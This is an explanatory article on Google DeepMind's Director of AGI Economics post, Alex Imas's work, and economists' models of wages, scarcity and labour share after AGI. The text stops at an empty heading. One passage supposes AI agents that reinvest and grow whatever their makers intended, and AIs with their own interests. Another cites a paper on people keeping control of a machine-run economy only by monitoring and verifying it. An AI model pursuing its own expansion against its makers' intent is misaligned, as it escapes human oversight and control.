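# Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Economist and the study of economies after AGI

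## What is the job, who holds it, and what does "post-AGI economics" mean?

Director of AGI Economics is a research post at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London. The holder studies how economies could work after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do at least the range of cognitive tasks people can do. Google DeepMind advertised the post as Chief AGI Economist in January 2026 and had retitled it by March. It hired Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, for the post that spring.

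Two main works have come out since. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies for managing economic disruption from AI. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) present a formal model of firms made up of people and AI, the subject of their technical paper *Organizing Intelligence*. Both belong to what Google DeepMind calls post-AGI economics, the study of production, pay, ownership and scarcity in an economy where AI can do most or all human work.

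### One vacancy, three titles

Google DeepMind had been looking for such an economist since at least September 2025. Its advertisement for a *Senior AI Economist* was online by 9 September, and the listing on the job board Built In gave a closing date of 31 October. The search evidently continued, since the company was still advertising for a senior AI economist in November, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026). By the time of that report, on 23 January, the job had become Chief AGI Economist, and by 7 March Google DeepMind was advertising it as *Director AGI Economics* (2026). The last change only renamed the vacancy, since the Director AGI Economics page on the job board Built In London has the same listing number as the Chief AGI Economist page and still has the old title in its address.

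The text barely changed between versions. In all of them, Google DeepMind wanted someone to lead a new line of research on post-AGI economics, "the future of scarcity, and the distribution of power and resources", that would look beyond near-term effects. The economist would set the research vision, build simulations, do basic research on the long-run effects of AGI, work with researchers across the lab and bring in outside experts. They would share their findings with the public and with senior people at the company, to inform its strategy.

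The Director listing includes a duty that the Senior AI Economist listing does not, "Building and managing a research team." It comes last, and every other item in the list starts with an imperative verb ("Lead", "Design", "Conduct"), which suggests that somebody added it late. The role became more senior and gained a team, but its research questions stayed the same.

Google DeepMind asked specifically for "agent-based" simulations, in which a modeller writes rules of behaviour for thousands of separate households and firms, sets them trading, and watches what prices and wages emerge. The "agents" are any simulated actors, and need not be AI agents. The method suits questions for which there is no historical data to fit a model to. Its weakness is that the modeller has to guess the rules, and may guess wrongly how people would behave in an economy nobody has lived in.

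Google DeepMind asked for a doctorate in economics or a related field, or equivalent practical experience, and for deep expertise in at least one of five areas: economic modelling, economic forecasting, agent-based simulation, public choice theory and institutional economics. Public choice theory applies economic reasoning to voters, politicians and officials. Institutional economics studies the rules and organisations, such as property law and the firm, within which people trade. These two areas fit the phrase about the distribution of power, because if AI did most of the work, who owned it and who wrote the rules would matter at least as much as how much it produced. Programming skills and experience with policymakers were an advantage but not required.

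Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind and its Chief AGI Scientist, explained the hire in a post on X, writing that AGI was "now on the horizon" and would "deeply transform many things, including the economy". The economist would report directly to Legg and lead a small team, according to Telecomlive's *Google DeepMind co-founder and chief AGI scientist Shane Legg shares hiring post*. Asked what "on the horizon" meant, Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to Aigazine, an AI news site. Minimal AGI is the lowest of the levels Legg had described a little earlier in a company podcast, *The arrival of AGI* (2025), and full AGI is the highest. In the model that Imas's group later built, minimal AGI means AI about as capable as the average person but short of the best human in every skill.

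An even chance of that within two or three years is a decent argument for starting the economic research now, because such research is slow. But this is one person's estimate, and it is about what AI can do, not when the economy will change. Imas wrote in November 2026 that AI agents had improved exponentially while the broader economy seemed "almost remarkably unchanged".

### Alex Imas and the people around the post

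The evidence for the exact date of the appointment is thin. Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (2026), an aggregator's summary, dates the announcement to 8 May 2026, in a post by Imas on X that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, shared. Imas has since confirmed the move in his newsletter feed without giving a date. A May announcement is consistent with Lichtenberg's Fortune profile of 19 April, *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope* (2026), which still described Imas only as a University of Chicago economist.

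Imas came to AI from behavioural economics, which uses psychology and experiments to study how people make choices. As Lichtenberg noted, his research has appeared in two leading economics journals, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *American Economic Review*, and in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. With the Nobel laureate Richard Thaler, he wrote an updated edition of *The Winner's Curse*, a classic on the ways people depart from economic theory. Devin Pope, introducing him at an event of Chicago Booth, the university's business school, said Imas knew more psychology than almost all psychologists and more behavioural economics than almost all behavioural economists. Introductions tend to exaggerate, but his knowledge is broad, and some of his earlier research bears on the new job. He and Kristof Madarasz had run experiments on how much more people will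 pay for a thing once they learn that others cannot have it.

The wider public knew Imas for his newsletter, *Ghosts of Electricity*. In early 2026 he wrote there, sometimes with co-authors, about who uses AI, what it does to productivity, and how automation affects jobs. One post was about whether overwork makes AI agents Marxist. Lichtenberg reported that the bank Morgan Stanley told investors in March to follow Imas on AI and employment. This work was less optimistic than its later reputation. "My first reaction was to be very scared," Imas told Fortune. He took seriously the possibility that high unemployment would slow the whole economy, though he thought the economy was unlikely to shrink.

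This is a slightly odd fit for the listing. Behavioural economics was not among its five fields, and much of the newsletter tracked the near-term effects that the job was meant to look beyond. Imas also has little faith in economic forecasting, which was one of the five. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that economists had been "famously terrible" at it, according to Patel's transcript. But Imas did have a theory about demand, that is, about what people will still want from other people when machines can make nearly everything else. Economists who model automation often take demand as given, but it may be the part of the problem that most needs work if machines can supply almost anything.

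When Patel interviewed him, Imas was Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind and still a professor of economics at the University of Chicago.

Judging by its bylines, the group is small. Julian Jacobs, an economist and research scientist at Google DeepMind, is the first author of the policy essay. Andrew Koh co-wrote the model of firms. He has also written with Andrey Fradkin and Brian Jabarian on economists' forecasts for the labour market, which they found to vary widely. Legg is the model's third author. Heads of research areas don't usually co-write economics papers, so his involvement suggests that the reporting line in the hiring post was more than a formality.

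By April 2025, Google DeepMind was already recruiting for a "post-AGI" effort that went beyond economics. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* quoted the listing, which covered economics, law, health and wellbeing, education, machine consciousness and the step from AGI to superintelligence. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research* (2026), posted on 18 June, was for a social scientist to study political institutions, sociology, economics, law and human relationships. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, two years of machine learning or AI research, and two years of research in one of the social fields. The later listing is more practical in tone, and the work includes building "measurement infrastructure and evaluation frameworks" for the effects of AGI on society and mapping possible outcomes. It omits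 machine consciousness, which a listing for social scientists was unlikely to include.

Much of this work has had a public outlet since 16 September 2026, when the DeepMind Institute launched. The institute is a forum for researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and elsewhere to argue about the effects of AGI on society, and one of its aims is to make academic research readable for the public, according to *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026). Its three directors are Legg, who is also managing editor; James Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society; and Demis Hassabis. In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

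The DeepMind Institute is a platform for essays, though its name may suggest otherwise, and its pieces carry a disclaimer that they are not Google's official view. Imas and Jacobs work for Google DeepMind and publish through the Institute. The policy essay was among its first pieces, along with one by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan on keeping AI reasoning readable and one by Stephen Cave on utopianism. *The Economics of Intelligence* followed on 29 October. Economists tend to leave the question of what work is for to others, but the Institute has also published an essay on it.

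### The vocabulary

AGI has no agreed definition, and the differences matter for the economics. The Institute's launch essay defines it as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Legg's minimal AGI is a much lower bar. In general terms, AGI would be software that, like a capable new office worker, can process invoices, handle a customer's complaint, sort out a muddled spreadsheet and learn a new task from a colleague's explanation. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would clearly exceed the best people across domains, for example by giving a better diagnosis than a hospital's best doctor and drafting a better contract than its best lawyer.

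The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of buildings, land, machines and companies. Suppose a café has £100 left after paying its suppliers. If £60 goes to the staff and £40 to the landlord and the owner, its labour share is 60%. The share for whole economies is also roughly 60%, and it has stayed near there for a very long time, as Patel and Imas discussed. This steadiness is one of the "Kaldor facts", the regularities that Nicholas Kaldor said any theory of growth should explain. Imas finds it very surprising, given how much work machines have taken over since the Industrial Revolution. Economists disagree about whether the share has fallen in the past few decades, partly because the accounting rules have changed.

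One explanation for the steadiness is that labour and capital have been complements, meaning each is worth more in the presence of the other. A taxi firm needs both cars and drivers, so cheaper cars do not put drivers out of work, and may well raise the demand for them. A driverless taxi makes capital a substitute for labour, meaning one can stand in for the other. The firm can then buy the car alone, and the driver competes with the software.

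Elasticity measures relations of this kind as the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. If a café raises its prices by 10% and sells 5% fewer coffees, the price elasticity of demand is 0.5 (ignoring the minus sign). Income elasticity measures how demand changes with income. People whose income rises by 10% may spend 15% more on restaurant meals, an elasticity of 1.5, and hardly any more on salt.

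The elasticity that matters most for wages is the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, which economists write as σ. Let *K* be the quantity of machines a firm uses and *L* the quantity of labour, with *r* the cost of using a machine and *w* the wage. Then, for small changes,

σ = (percentage change in *K*/*L*) ÷ (percentage change in *w*/*r*).

Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. If σ is 0.5, firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker. Each machine is now about 10% cheaper relative to a worker, so total spending on machines falls by roughly 5% relative to the wage bill, and the labour share rises. If σ is 2, firms use 20% more machines per worker, spending on machines rises by roughly 10% relative to the wage bill, and the labour share falls. If σ is exactly 1, the shares don't change. Cheaper machines can therefore raise or lower the workers'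 share, depending on σ. An AI that can do a whole job by itself raises σ for that job. Nobody has measured how much it would raise σ across an economy, because such AI is not yet in wide use.

### Labour that can be copied

Most forecasts of automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a new machine takes over. Whatever the machine makes gets cheaper, so customers spend the money they save on other things, and firms hire people to provide them. Around 1900, about 40% of American workers farmed. Today under 2% do, and employment has moved to other industries. In the early nineteenth century, the economist David Ricardo predicted that machines would take the jobs of the day and feared mass unemployment. In Imas's telling, Ricardo was right that those jobs would disappear, but mass unemployment didn't follow because people spent the savings on services he had not imagined.

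That story assumes that the new thing needs people, as everything so far has. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, used the supply chain to explain this to Patel. A factory may run with almost no staff, but people built its machines, and other people mined and shipped what went into them. When payments along the whole supply chain are counted, the capital share of American computer and electronic products is around 50%, far below 100%. Trammell argued that, in this sense, nothing has yet been completely automated. Trammell and Imas both expect that, for at least some goods, machines will come to do every step from the mine to the shop, and buyers won't care whether a person was involved at any of them. Trammell called this a qualitative shift.

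AGI would change how the supply of labour grows. A country that wants twice as many nurses has to train people for years, and eventually it runs out of people, whereas the owner of an AI system that can do a job can double the number of copies by adding chips and electricity. If a copy can do an hour of bookkeeping for £2 of computing, a firm has no reason to pay a person much more than £2 for the same hour, unless its customers mind AI doing the work. The bookkeeper's pay then depends on the price of computing and how fast it falls.

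It also changes how growth works. In standard models, each additional machine adds less output than the last, because machines need people to work them. A tenth espresso machine is of little use to a café with two baristas. If machines can run without people, that limit disappears, but growth may still be limited by energy, land, raw materials or the time it takes to build a power station. When post-AGI economists talk about "the future of scarcity", they mean in large part which of these will limit growth first.

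None of this settles who ends up with the income. Trammell pointed out that fully automating some goods has an ambiguous effect on the overall capital share, since people may get their fill of those goods and spend the rest of their money on things that only people can provide. Post-AGI economics also raises questions that a forecast of accounting job losses by 2030 can ignore, such as who owns the copies, what people live on if their work no longer sells for much, and who has political power when governments no longer depend on taxing wages. Researchers outside Google DeepMind have approached the problem in other ways. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 447* (2026), "Some Simple Economics of AGI", a paper from MIT, Washington University and UCLA, treats checking as the scarce resource and concludes that people will control and benefit from a machine-run economy only to the extent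 that they put effort into monitoring and verifying what the machines do.

There is no data from a post-AGI economy, so Imas suggested in the conversation with Patel that economists work backwards. They would assume an outcome, such as the labour share falling to zero or not moving at all, write down a model in which that happens, see which assumptions it needs, and then measure whether those assumptions hold. He complained that economists lack even basic measurements, such as how demand for most goods responds to price or which jobs are appearing and disappearing, and called for "a Manhattan Project for data". His approach is honest about what economists don't know, but it produces scenarios without probabilities, which a government deciding what to do next year would want. For probabilities, Imas would look to prediction markets, which pool many people's bets, over any single economist's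 forecast.

### Is it too early?

The obvious objection to this work is that it plans for something that may not happen. When the post-AGI team first advertised in April 2025, 404 Media opened its report by observing, fairly at the time, that no leading lab had presented any evidence that it was close to AGI, however it defined the term.

By late 2026 the complaint is weaker because AI systems can do more, though Google DeepMind itself doesn't treat it as settled. The Institute's launch essay says that current systems still fail at some basic tasks but that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon", according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. That prediction comes from people with a stake in it. Legg told the Financial Times at the same time that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. Imas told Lichtenberg in April that people who still dismissed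 AI as hype were probably judging it by a chatbot from years ago. He said AI would stay "jagged", much better at some things than others, but that in time even its low points would be impressive.

An objection that has held up better is that AGI may not be a well-defined concept. The economist Tyler Cowen raised it at the lab's London office in July, though he accepted that very powerful AI was coming. Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, preferred to think of a continuum with no particular point on it. If he is right, "post-AGI" has no start date, and it makes little sense to argue over whether the lab is early or late. The group's answer, as Imas describes it, is to define minimal AGI and the stages after it as levels of capability distinguished by how they change markets, employment and wages. A continuum of ability can still have points where firms start to behave differently,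 and the group is using its model to try to find them.

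## If machines can do the work, what stays scarce and who gets paid?

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that people stay scarce and that others will pay to have them involved. Imas starts with goods whose buyers don't care who made them, such as phones and tables. AI makes these goods cheap, which leaves buyers better off, and richer people shift their spending towards things with a high income elasticity, such as restaurant meals. If part of what they want is another person's involvement, spending and jobs move to work that a machine can't take over without spoiling it.

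Such work also becomes more expensive relative to everything else, because phones can become ten times cheaper to make while a nurse still can't care for ten times as many patients. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease and usually treat it as a problem. Imas sees it as good news, because the rising price of a nurse's time goes to the nurse as pay.

The first steps have happened before, when Americans left the farms. Imas relies on a 2021 paper by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who estimated that rising incomes explain over 75% of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services, and changing prices about a quarter. The rich already spend the way he describes. In a 2022 US government survey, the top fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the gap was much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. This is good evidence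 that richer people buy more services, but weaker evidence that they want a person to provide them, because most of these services have never been available without one.

### The relational sector

Imas uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where human involvement adds to a product's value. He told Patel that performers, such as ballerinas, were "the wrong reference class". He defines the sector by tasks within jobs. A doctor, for example, fills in insurance forms, calls drug companies and sees patients. Suppose AI did all of this except telling patients their diagnosis and supporting them through it. If patients would pay more for a person to do that part, the doctor's job would be relational, even though AI did most of it.

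Economists could measure the value of human involvement by offering people two versions of a service, one with no human in it and one with a human doing a single task, and comparing what they would pay. If patients would pay £60 for a fully automated consultation and £90 for one in which a doctor delivers the news, the doctor's involvement is worth £30. If that takes the doctor half an hour, the job can pay at most £60 an hour. If patients would pay only £5 extra, the job probably disappears. Imas admits that nobody has collected such data across the economy.

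Without it, estimates of the sector's size are rough. Imas notes that education, care, hospitality, therapy and similar local services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. But that figure counts everyone in those fields, including workers whose customers might not mind if a machine replaced them. He also cites Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided that this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. One company is weak evidence for a theory of the whole economy, though the case is surprising because coffee-making is so easy to mechanise.

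People will keep some jobs for other reasons. A client may want a lawyer who holds a licence and can take the blame, which Imas does not count as relational. Trammell expects licensing and liability rules like these to be temporary, because societies have reorganised their politics many times and would probably do so again if AI did the work much better.

He predicts that the relational sector will grow as machine-made goods get cheaper, and that this will stop labour's share of income from shrinking to nothing. He does not predict that the share will rise or even hold steady. He also limits the claim to rich countries. Poorer countries that depend on exporting standard goods could lose their customers before they have the income to support a relational sector.

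### What the art prints showed

The last step of the argument, that people value a human maker for their own sake, needs separate evidence. Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid real money for physical art prints, under rules that gave them a reason to bid what the print was worth to them. They told some bidders that a person had made the print and others that AI had. They also varied whether the print was described as the only copy or one of 500.

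According to Imas's essay, people valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of 500. For an AI-made print, the increase was 21%. Imas thinks this is because people see anything AI makes as reproducible, however few copies exist, while a unique print by a person feels like a connection with the artist.

Imas made a stronger claim to Patel, that the number of copies made no difference to the value of the AI print. That doesn't match the essay's 21%, unless the figure was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The essay gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so we can't tell, and its written figures are safer to use.

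The experiment builds on Imas's earlier work with Madarasz on how much more people pay for what others can't have. *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* found that the premium grew as more people were barred from getting the good, and that auction bids rose when the experimenters shut out some bidders at random. In some experiments, the price people would pay roughly doubled. The participants were anonymous, so they were not showing off. This matters for the larger argument because a desire to have what others lack is hard to satisfy however rich everyone becomes, since only one person can own the only copy of something.

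But the print experiment is weak evidence about nurses. It measured how much exclusivity adds to the value of an object that people buy largely for its story, which is close to the best case for the theory. A patient who wants a kind nurse isn't hoping that other patients will go without one. Imas argues, plausibly, that the nurse's warmth and attention are valuable in themselves, but the experiment did not test that.

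Other researchers have found the same preference in the arts. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people rated the same paintings lower for beauty, profundity and worth after hearing that a machine had made them, with similar results for music. Because only the label changes, these studies isolate the effect of the belief well, but they are weaker evidence of how people shop. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a real marketplace for images and found that buyers treated AI-made images as substitutes for human-made ones. Someone who needs a picture for a brochure may not care who drew it. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, in research summarised by UCLA Anderson Review, found that clients on the freelancing site Upwork put less value on a freelancer's credentials and reputation in fields where AI can do much of the work.

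The preference might also fade as people get used to AI. Imas takes this possibility seriously and mentions the view that people will eventually find an AI therapist better than a human one. He tentatively answers that people who prefer human company are more likely to find partners and have children, so evolution should maintain or strengthen the preference. Even if he is right, natural selection takes many generations, too long to help therapists who lose clients in the 2030s.

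### Why new goods may absorb the money

Trammell accepts that some goods, such as a concert with human performers, need a person by definition. He calls these goods "human-intrinsic" and doubts that people will spend most of their money on them. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000. They notice that herders are getting better at producing horses, cheese and yurts, that nobody can use an unlimited number of horses, and that a song takes as much work to sing as ever. So they predict that their descendants will spend nearly all their money on singers.

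A thousand years later, people spend almost none of their income on singers. They found other things to buy, such as cars and smartphones, that no number of horses could replace. The Mongolian economists were right about horses but wrongly assumed that the list of goods was fixed. An AI that can do research would add to that list faster than people ever have.

The comparison is a little unfair to Imas, who has already said performers are the wrong example. Teachers, nurses and carers make up a much larger share of the economy than singers do, and that share has grown. But people have never been able to choose a machine for these jobs, so the growth can't show whether they would still have paid for a human, and history is a poor guide for both sides.

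Trammell's soda example partly avoids this problem, because anyone can make a drink. Coca-Cola's original recipe made up over half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up under a fifth today. Plenty of people love it and the company controls the supply, yet rivals kept inventing alternatives that were good enough. But people may care more about whether a human does the work than about whether a drink is Coke. They still prefer to watch Magnus Carlsen play chess, although computers play better.

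The two economists also disagree about what can be learned from how the rich spend. Imas points to today's billionaires, who he says buy a lot of handmade clothes, art and food. Trammell replied in a comment under Imas's essay that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet the share that goes to performers is still about zero even though people are now hundreds of times richer. Both cite the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to make, but that labour's share of income still fell as the country got richer, because new technology outweighed the effect of higher incomes. Trammell has the stronger argument about labour's long-run share. Imas replies that he is asking which sectors will employ people, a different question that Hubmer's result doesn't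 settle.

If the whole supply chain were automated, from the mine to the shop, Trammell's case would be stronger, because none of the money people spent on the goods it produced would go to workers. Robots could then build more robots without people, while the number of ballerinas stayed the same. Robots would become very cheap, and total spending on them would depend on whether people kept finding new uses for them.

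The evidence from computing is mixed. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, a result Patel attributed to the economist Chad Jones. Trammell jokes that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power for the same money, means that the value of computation halves every 18 months because people are running out of uses for it. AI may have ended that decline. Patel noted that an Nvidia H100, an AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though newer chips were much better.

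Human work may also have to compete for people's money with other things that will stay scarce, such as natural beaches, minerals and historical artefacts. Time will stay scarce too. Trammell would pay not to watch most films, and if machines make entertainment good enough, people could turn down even a free ticket to a human play because they have better ways to spend the evening.

### A two-sector example

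Trammell's essay has a simple formula that shows how both outcomes can come from the same tastes. Suppose that machines make everything except human services such as concerts. Each person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*),

where *K* is the quantity of machine goods per person, *L* is the quantity of human services and e is about 2.718. The first part can never exceed 10 and the second can never exceed 1, so human services are a minor pleasure that people could live without. Set *L* at 1 and keep it there, since the number of workers per person doesn't grow.

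In a competitive market, the price of a good is proportional to the satisfaction that the last unit adds. That is 10e^−*K* for machine goods and e^−1, or about 0.37, for human services. Multiplying each price by its quantity gives spending, so labour's share of all spending is

0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 10*K*e^−*K*).

When *K* is 1, people spend 3.68 on machine goods and 0.37 on human services, and labour's share is 9%. When *K* is 5, spending on machine goods falls to 0.34 and labour's share rises to 52%, and when *K* is 10, labour's share is 99%. This happens because people have so many machine goods that one more is worth almost nothing to them, not because they like concerts more than before.

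If engineers invent new kinds of machine good, each as enjoyable as the first, and machine output is split equally among *N* kinds, spending on machine goods becomes 10*K*e^(−*K*/*N*), because people tire of each kind separately.

| Machine goods per person (*K*) | Kinds of machine good (*N*) | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 1 | 52% |
| 10 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 3 | 9% |
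| 10 | 10 | 1% |

Three kinds are enough to bring labour's share back to where it started, even though output has grown tenfold. So invention doesn't need to keep pace with production to cancel labour's gain, at least with these tastes. New kinds of human service would help workers, but because the hours of human work are limited, they could raise the 1% in the last row to no more than about 3%, however many kinds there were.

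The exact numbers depend on the formula, which real tastes don't follow exactly. The 99% result requires a hard limit on how much people can enjoy machine goods. If their enjoyment instead grew without limit, with the logarithm of the quantity, each doubling of output would halve the price and labour's share would stay the same. The outcome depends on how fast people tire of existing goods compared with how fast new ones arrive, and Imas agreed with this when he spoke to Patel. He said labour's share goes to zero if machines keep supplying new varieties fast enough and the human sector doesn't.

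Labour's share can fall without pay falling. In the last row, labour's share is a ninth of what it was in the first, but a worker's pay still buys the same quantity of machine goods, now spread over ten kinds. The share fell because the rest of the economy grew while the worker's income stayed the same.

### A wage set by the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar place from the side of production. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing without limit. In the long run, if AI does some of the same work, the wage for a skill is

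wage = *A* × CEU.

*A* is how much one more unit of computing adds to the economy's output. CEU stands for "compute-equivalent units", the computing a machine would need to replicate the most demanding work of people with that skill.

Suppose that replicating an hour of an electrician's hardest work takes computing that could otherwise produce £15 of goods. As with bookkeeping at £2 an hour, a firm will pay no more than the computing costs. In a competitive market it can't pay less either, because another firm would hire the electrician and free the computing for something else. The wage doesn't fall to zero, since computing always has other uses. But it stops rising with the economy, because an hour of the electrician's work saves the same amount of computing every year.

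Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if an economy needs more of it to keep growing, and "supplementary" if it doesn't. His examples of bottlenecks include energy, food and science. Machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, but they may leave some supplementary work entirely to people, perhaps including hospitality and live performance. Pay for that work is below the cost of automating it, since otherwise somebody would automate it.

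Labour's share then falls towards zero, even though wages do not. If workers and computing each earn £100 billion, labour's share is 50%. If computing grows a hundredfold, it earns £10 trillion, workers still earn £100 billion, and their share is 1%. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations per second, compared with perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 for a single human brain. The long-run limit for computers may be 10^54. On these figures, eight billion brains still have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all those computers. The figures are very rough, and AI might do a job with far less computing than a brain uses. But the end point Restrepo describes could be a long way off, and the theory doesn't specify when it would arrive.

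He also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they weren't, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land or energy, it would have to outbid the AI economy for them, and Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails, although he expects the damage to be limited. The result covers only total wages, so some workers could still lose heavily. Each skill's wage changes gradually if computing limits automation, but if the obstacle is working out how to automate a task, people can suddenly lose much of their pay when somebody succeeds.

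Restrepo and Imas make opposite assumptions about the human touch. Restrepo thinks that enough computing can make up for the lack of it. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best therapists in the world, knew them perfectly and was available at any hour, or would keep a sick child from a better diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. The diagnosis example is hard to argue with, but the therapist example is less convincing, because a client may want to be understood by somebody who has also been unhappy. If even a few such services can't be replaced at any price, his cap on wages doesn't apply to them.

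### Would anyone be left to buy things?

In a widely shared scenario from the research firm Citrini, office workers lose their jobs to machines and cut their spending until the economy shrinks. Imas worked out what that outcome would require. The income that workers lose goes to the owners of capital, so total spending would fall only if those owners wanted nothing more and also stopped investing.

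Suppose workers lose £100 and owners gain it. If the owners spend £30 on themselves and put £70 into data centres, total spending stays the same, though more of it goes on chips and less on groceries. Patel found it especially hard to believe that people with AGI would see no point in building more computing capacity to run it. According to Imas, Trammell's first response to the essay was that it was "pretty dumb" because its conditions were so implausible. Imas replied that the implausibility was the point. The relational sector makes the collapse even less likely, because owners who have enough gadgets can spend their money on status and other people's attention.

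This argument is convincing over a decade but less so over a few months, when owners might hold on to their cash while they decide what to build. An economy can also grow quickly while many people can't find work. Whether the gains reach people who have lost their jobs would depend on who owns the capital and on taxes and transfers.

### Owners who never have enough

Investment keeps the economy from shrinking, but it could also take away labour's share of income. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who buys some relational services, such as martial arts instruction and dancers for his wife's birthday. But most of his wealth is in Meta shares, and he would rather the company build data centres than pay him money to spend. When machines can build data centres by themselves, that money no longer goes to workers.

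People who never tire of capital also save more, so they come to own more of it. If two people start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 5% a year and the other by 2%, the first will be 95% of the total after a century. Trammell concludes that labour's share would depend in the long run on how the keenest savers use their money, and would fall to zero if they spent it all on machines. It would hardly matter whether they did so to settle space, to win a contest over who is richest, or to create as many happy artificial minds as possible.

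Imas doubts that many people are like this, because most want admiration as well as money, and past industrial fortunes paid for libraries. He argues that if people did tire of machine goods, returns on capital would fall and the rich would have less reason to keep investing. Trammell answers that some people have always wanted to accumulate without limit, but they died, and their heirs squandered the money or their foundations gave it away. Much longer lives, or trusts that kept investing, would remove that check. When Patel pressed the point that a few exceptions might be enough, Imas said he had nothing to say about that.

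AIs could have the same effect. Patel argued that competition would favour firms and AI agents that reinvest and grow, whatever their makers intended, and Imas saw no reason to expect an AI with its own interests to prefer dealing with people. Even then, the effect might not appear in official statistics. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only final consumption and investment, so labour's measured share would depend on whether statisticians treated such an AI as a consumer or as equipment. Trammell thought that labour's share "the way we usually count it" could stay high even in a world of self-replicating space probes.

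### What share do workers get now?

Statisticians already have trouble agreeing on labour's share. Figures for the United States include about 60%, 53.8% and 49.6%, which are all correct but measure different things.

The 53.8% is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for the third quarter of 2025, then the lowest since the series began in 1947, as Fortune (2026) reported. The share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. According to the bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), the share in the third quarter was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, which puts it at about 53%. The series divides the pay of all workers, including an estimate for the self-employed, by the value of what businesses outside farming produce. It leaves out government, so it isn't a share of GDP, although Popular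 Information and others have called it that.

The 49.6% is employees' pay and benefits divided by gross domestic income for the whole economy in the third quarter of 2026. It puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). It is lower partly because it leaves out what the self-employed earn from their work, and because gross domestic income includes sales taxes, the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, and depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings and machines.

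The 60% figure is partly historical. The Bureau's measure stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until it began to fall in 2001, as the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said in a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). But 60% can also be a current figure if depreciation is excluded from income. Depreciation makes up roughly a sixth of American gross income, and excluding it raises the 49.6% to just under 60%.

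Imas cites a paper by an economist named Atkinson that finds no fall in workers' share of national income under constant accounting rules. If the share has fallen, AI can't be the main cause, because most of the drop came long before chatbots. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the Bureau's measure was 63.9% at the start of 2000 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the movement of factory jobs abroad, with automation a more recent factor. The readings for 2026 are about a percentage point below the earlier range, and it is too early to tell whether AI contributed to that.

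## Why has capable AI changed the economy so little so far?

AI's most visible effect on the American economy by mid-2026 was a building boom. Companies were building data centres and filling them with chips so fast that memory prices jumped and added to overall inflation, according to the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. The effects of using AI were much harder to find. The economists judged that the effects on jobs were small and mixed, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably had older causes. Yet they also cited the "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as an example of AI speeding up research.

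Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, think that benchmarks are the wrong way to judge AI's economic effect. A benchmark gives one AI a set of problems and compares its score with a person's. But customers buy from firms, where people with different strengths divide up the work. An AI could outscore every person in a firm and still lose customers to the firm. When he announced the paper, Imas called the solo AI agent "the wrong economic object".

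(The title can cause confusion, because Gonzalez (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, had already used it in May for a Google DeepMind primer of 16 ideas about AI and management. It is a different document.)

### Competence and coordination

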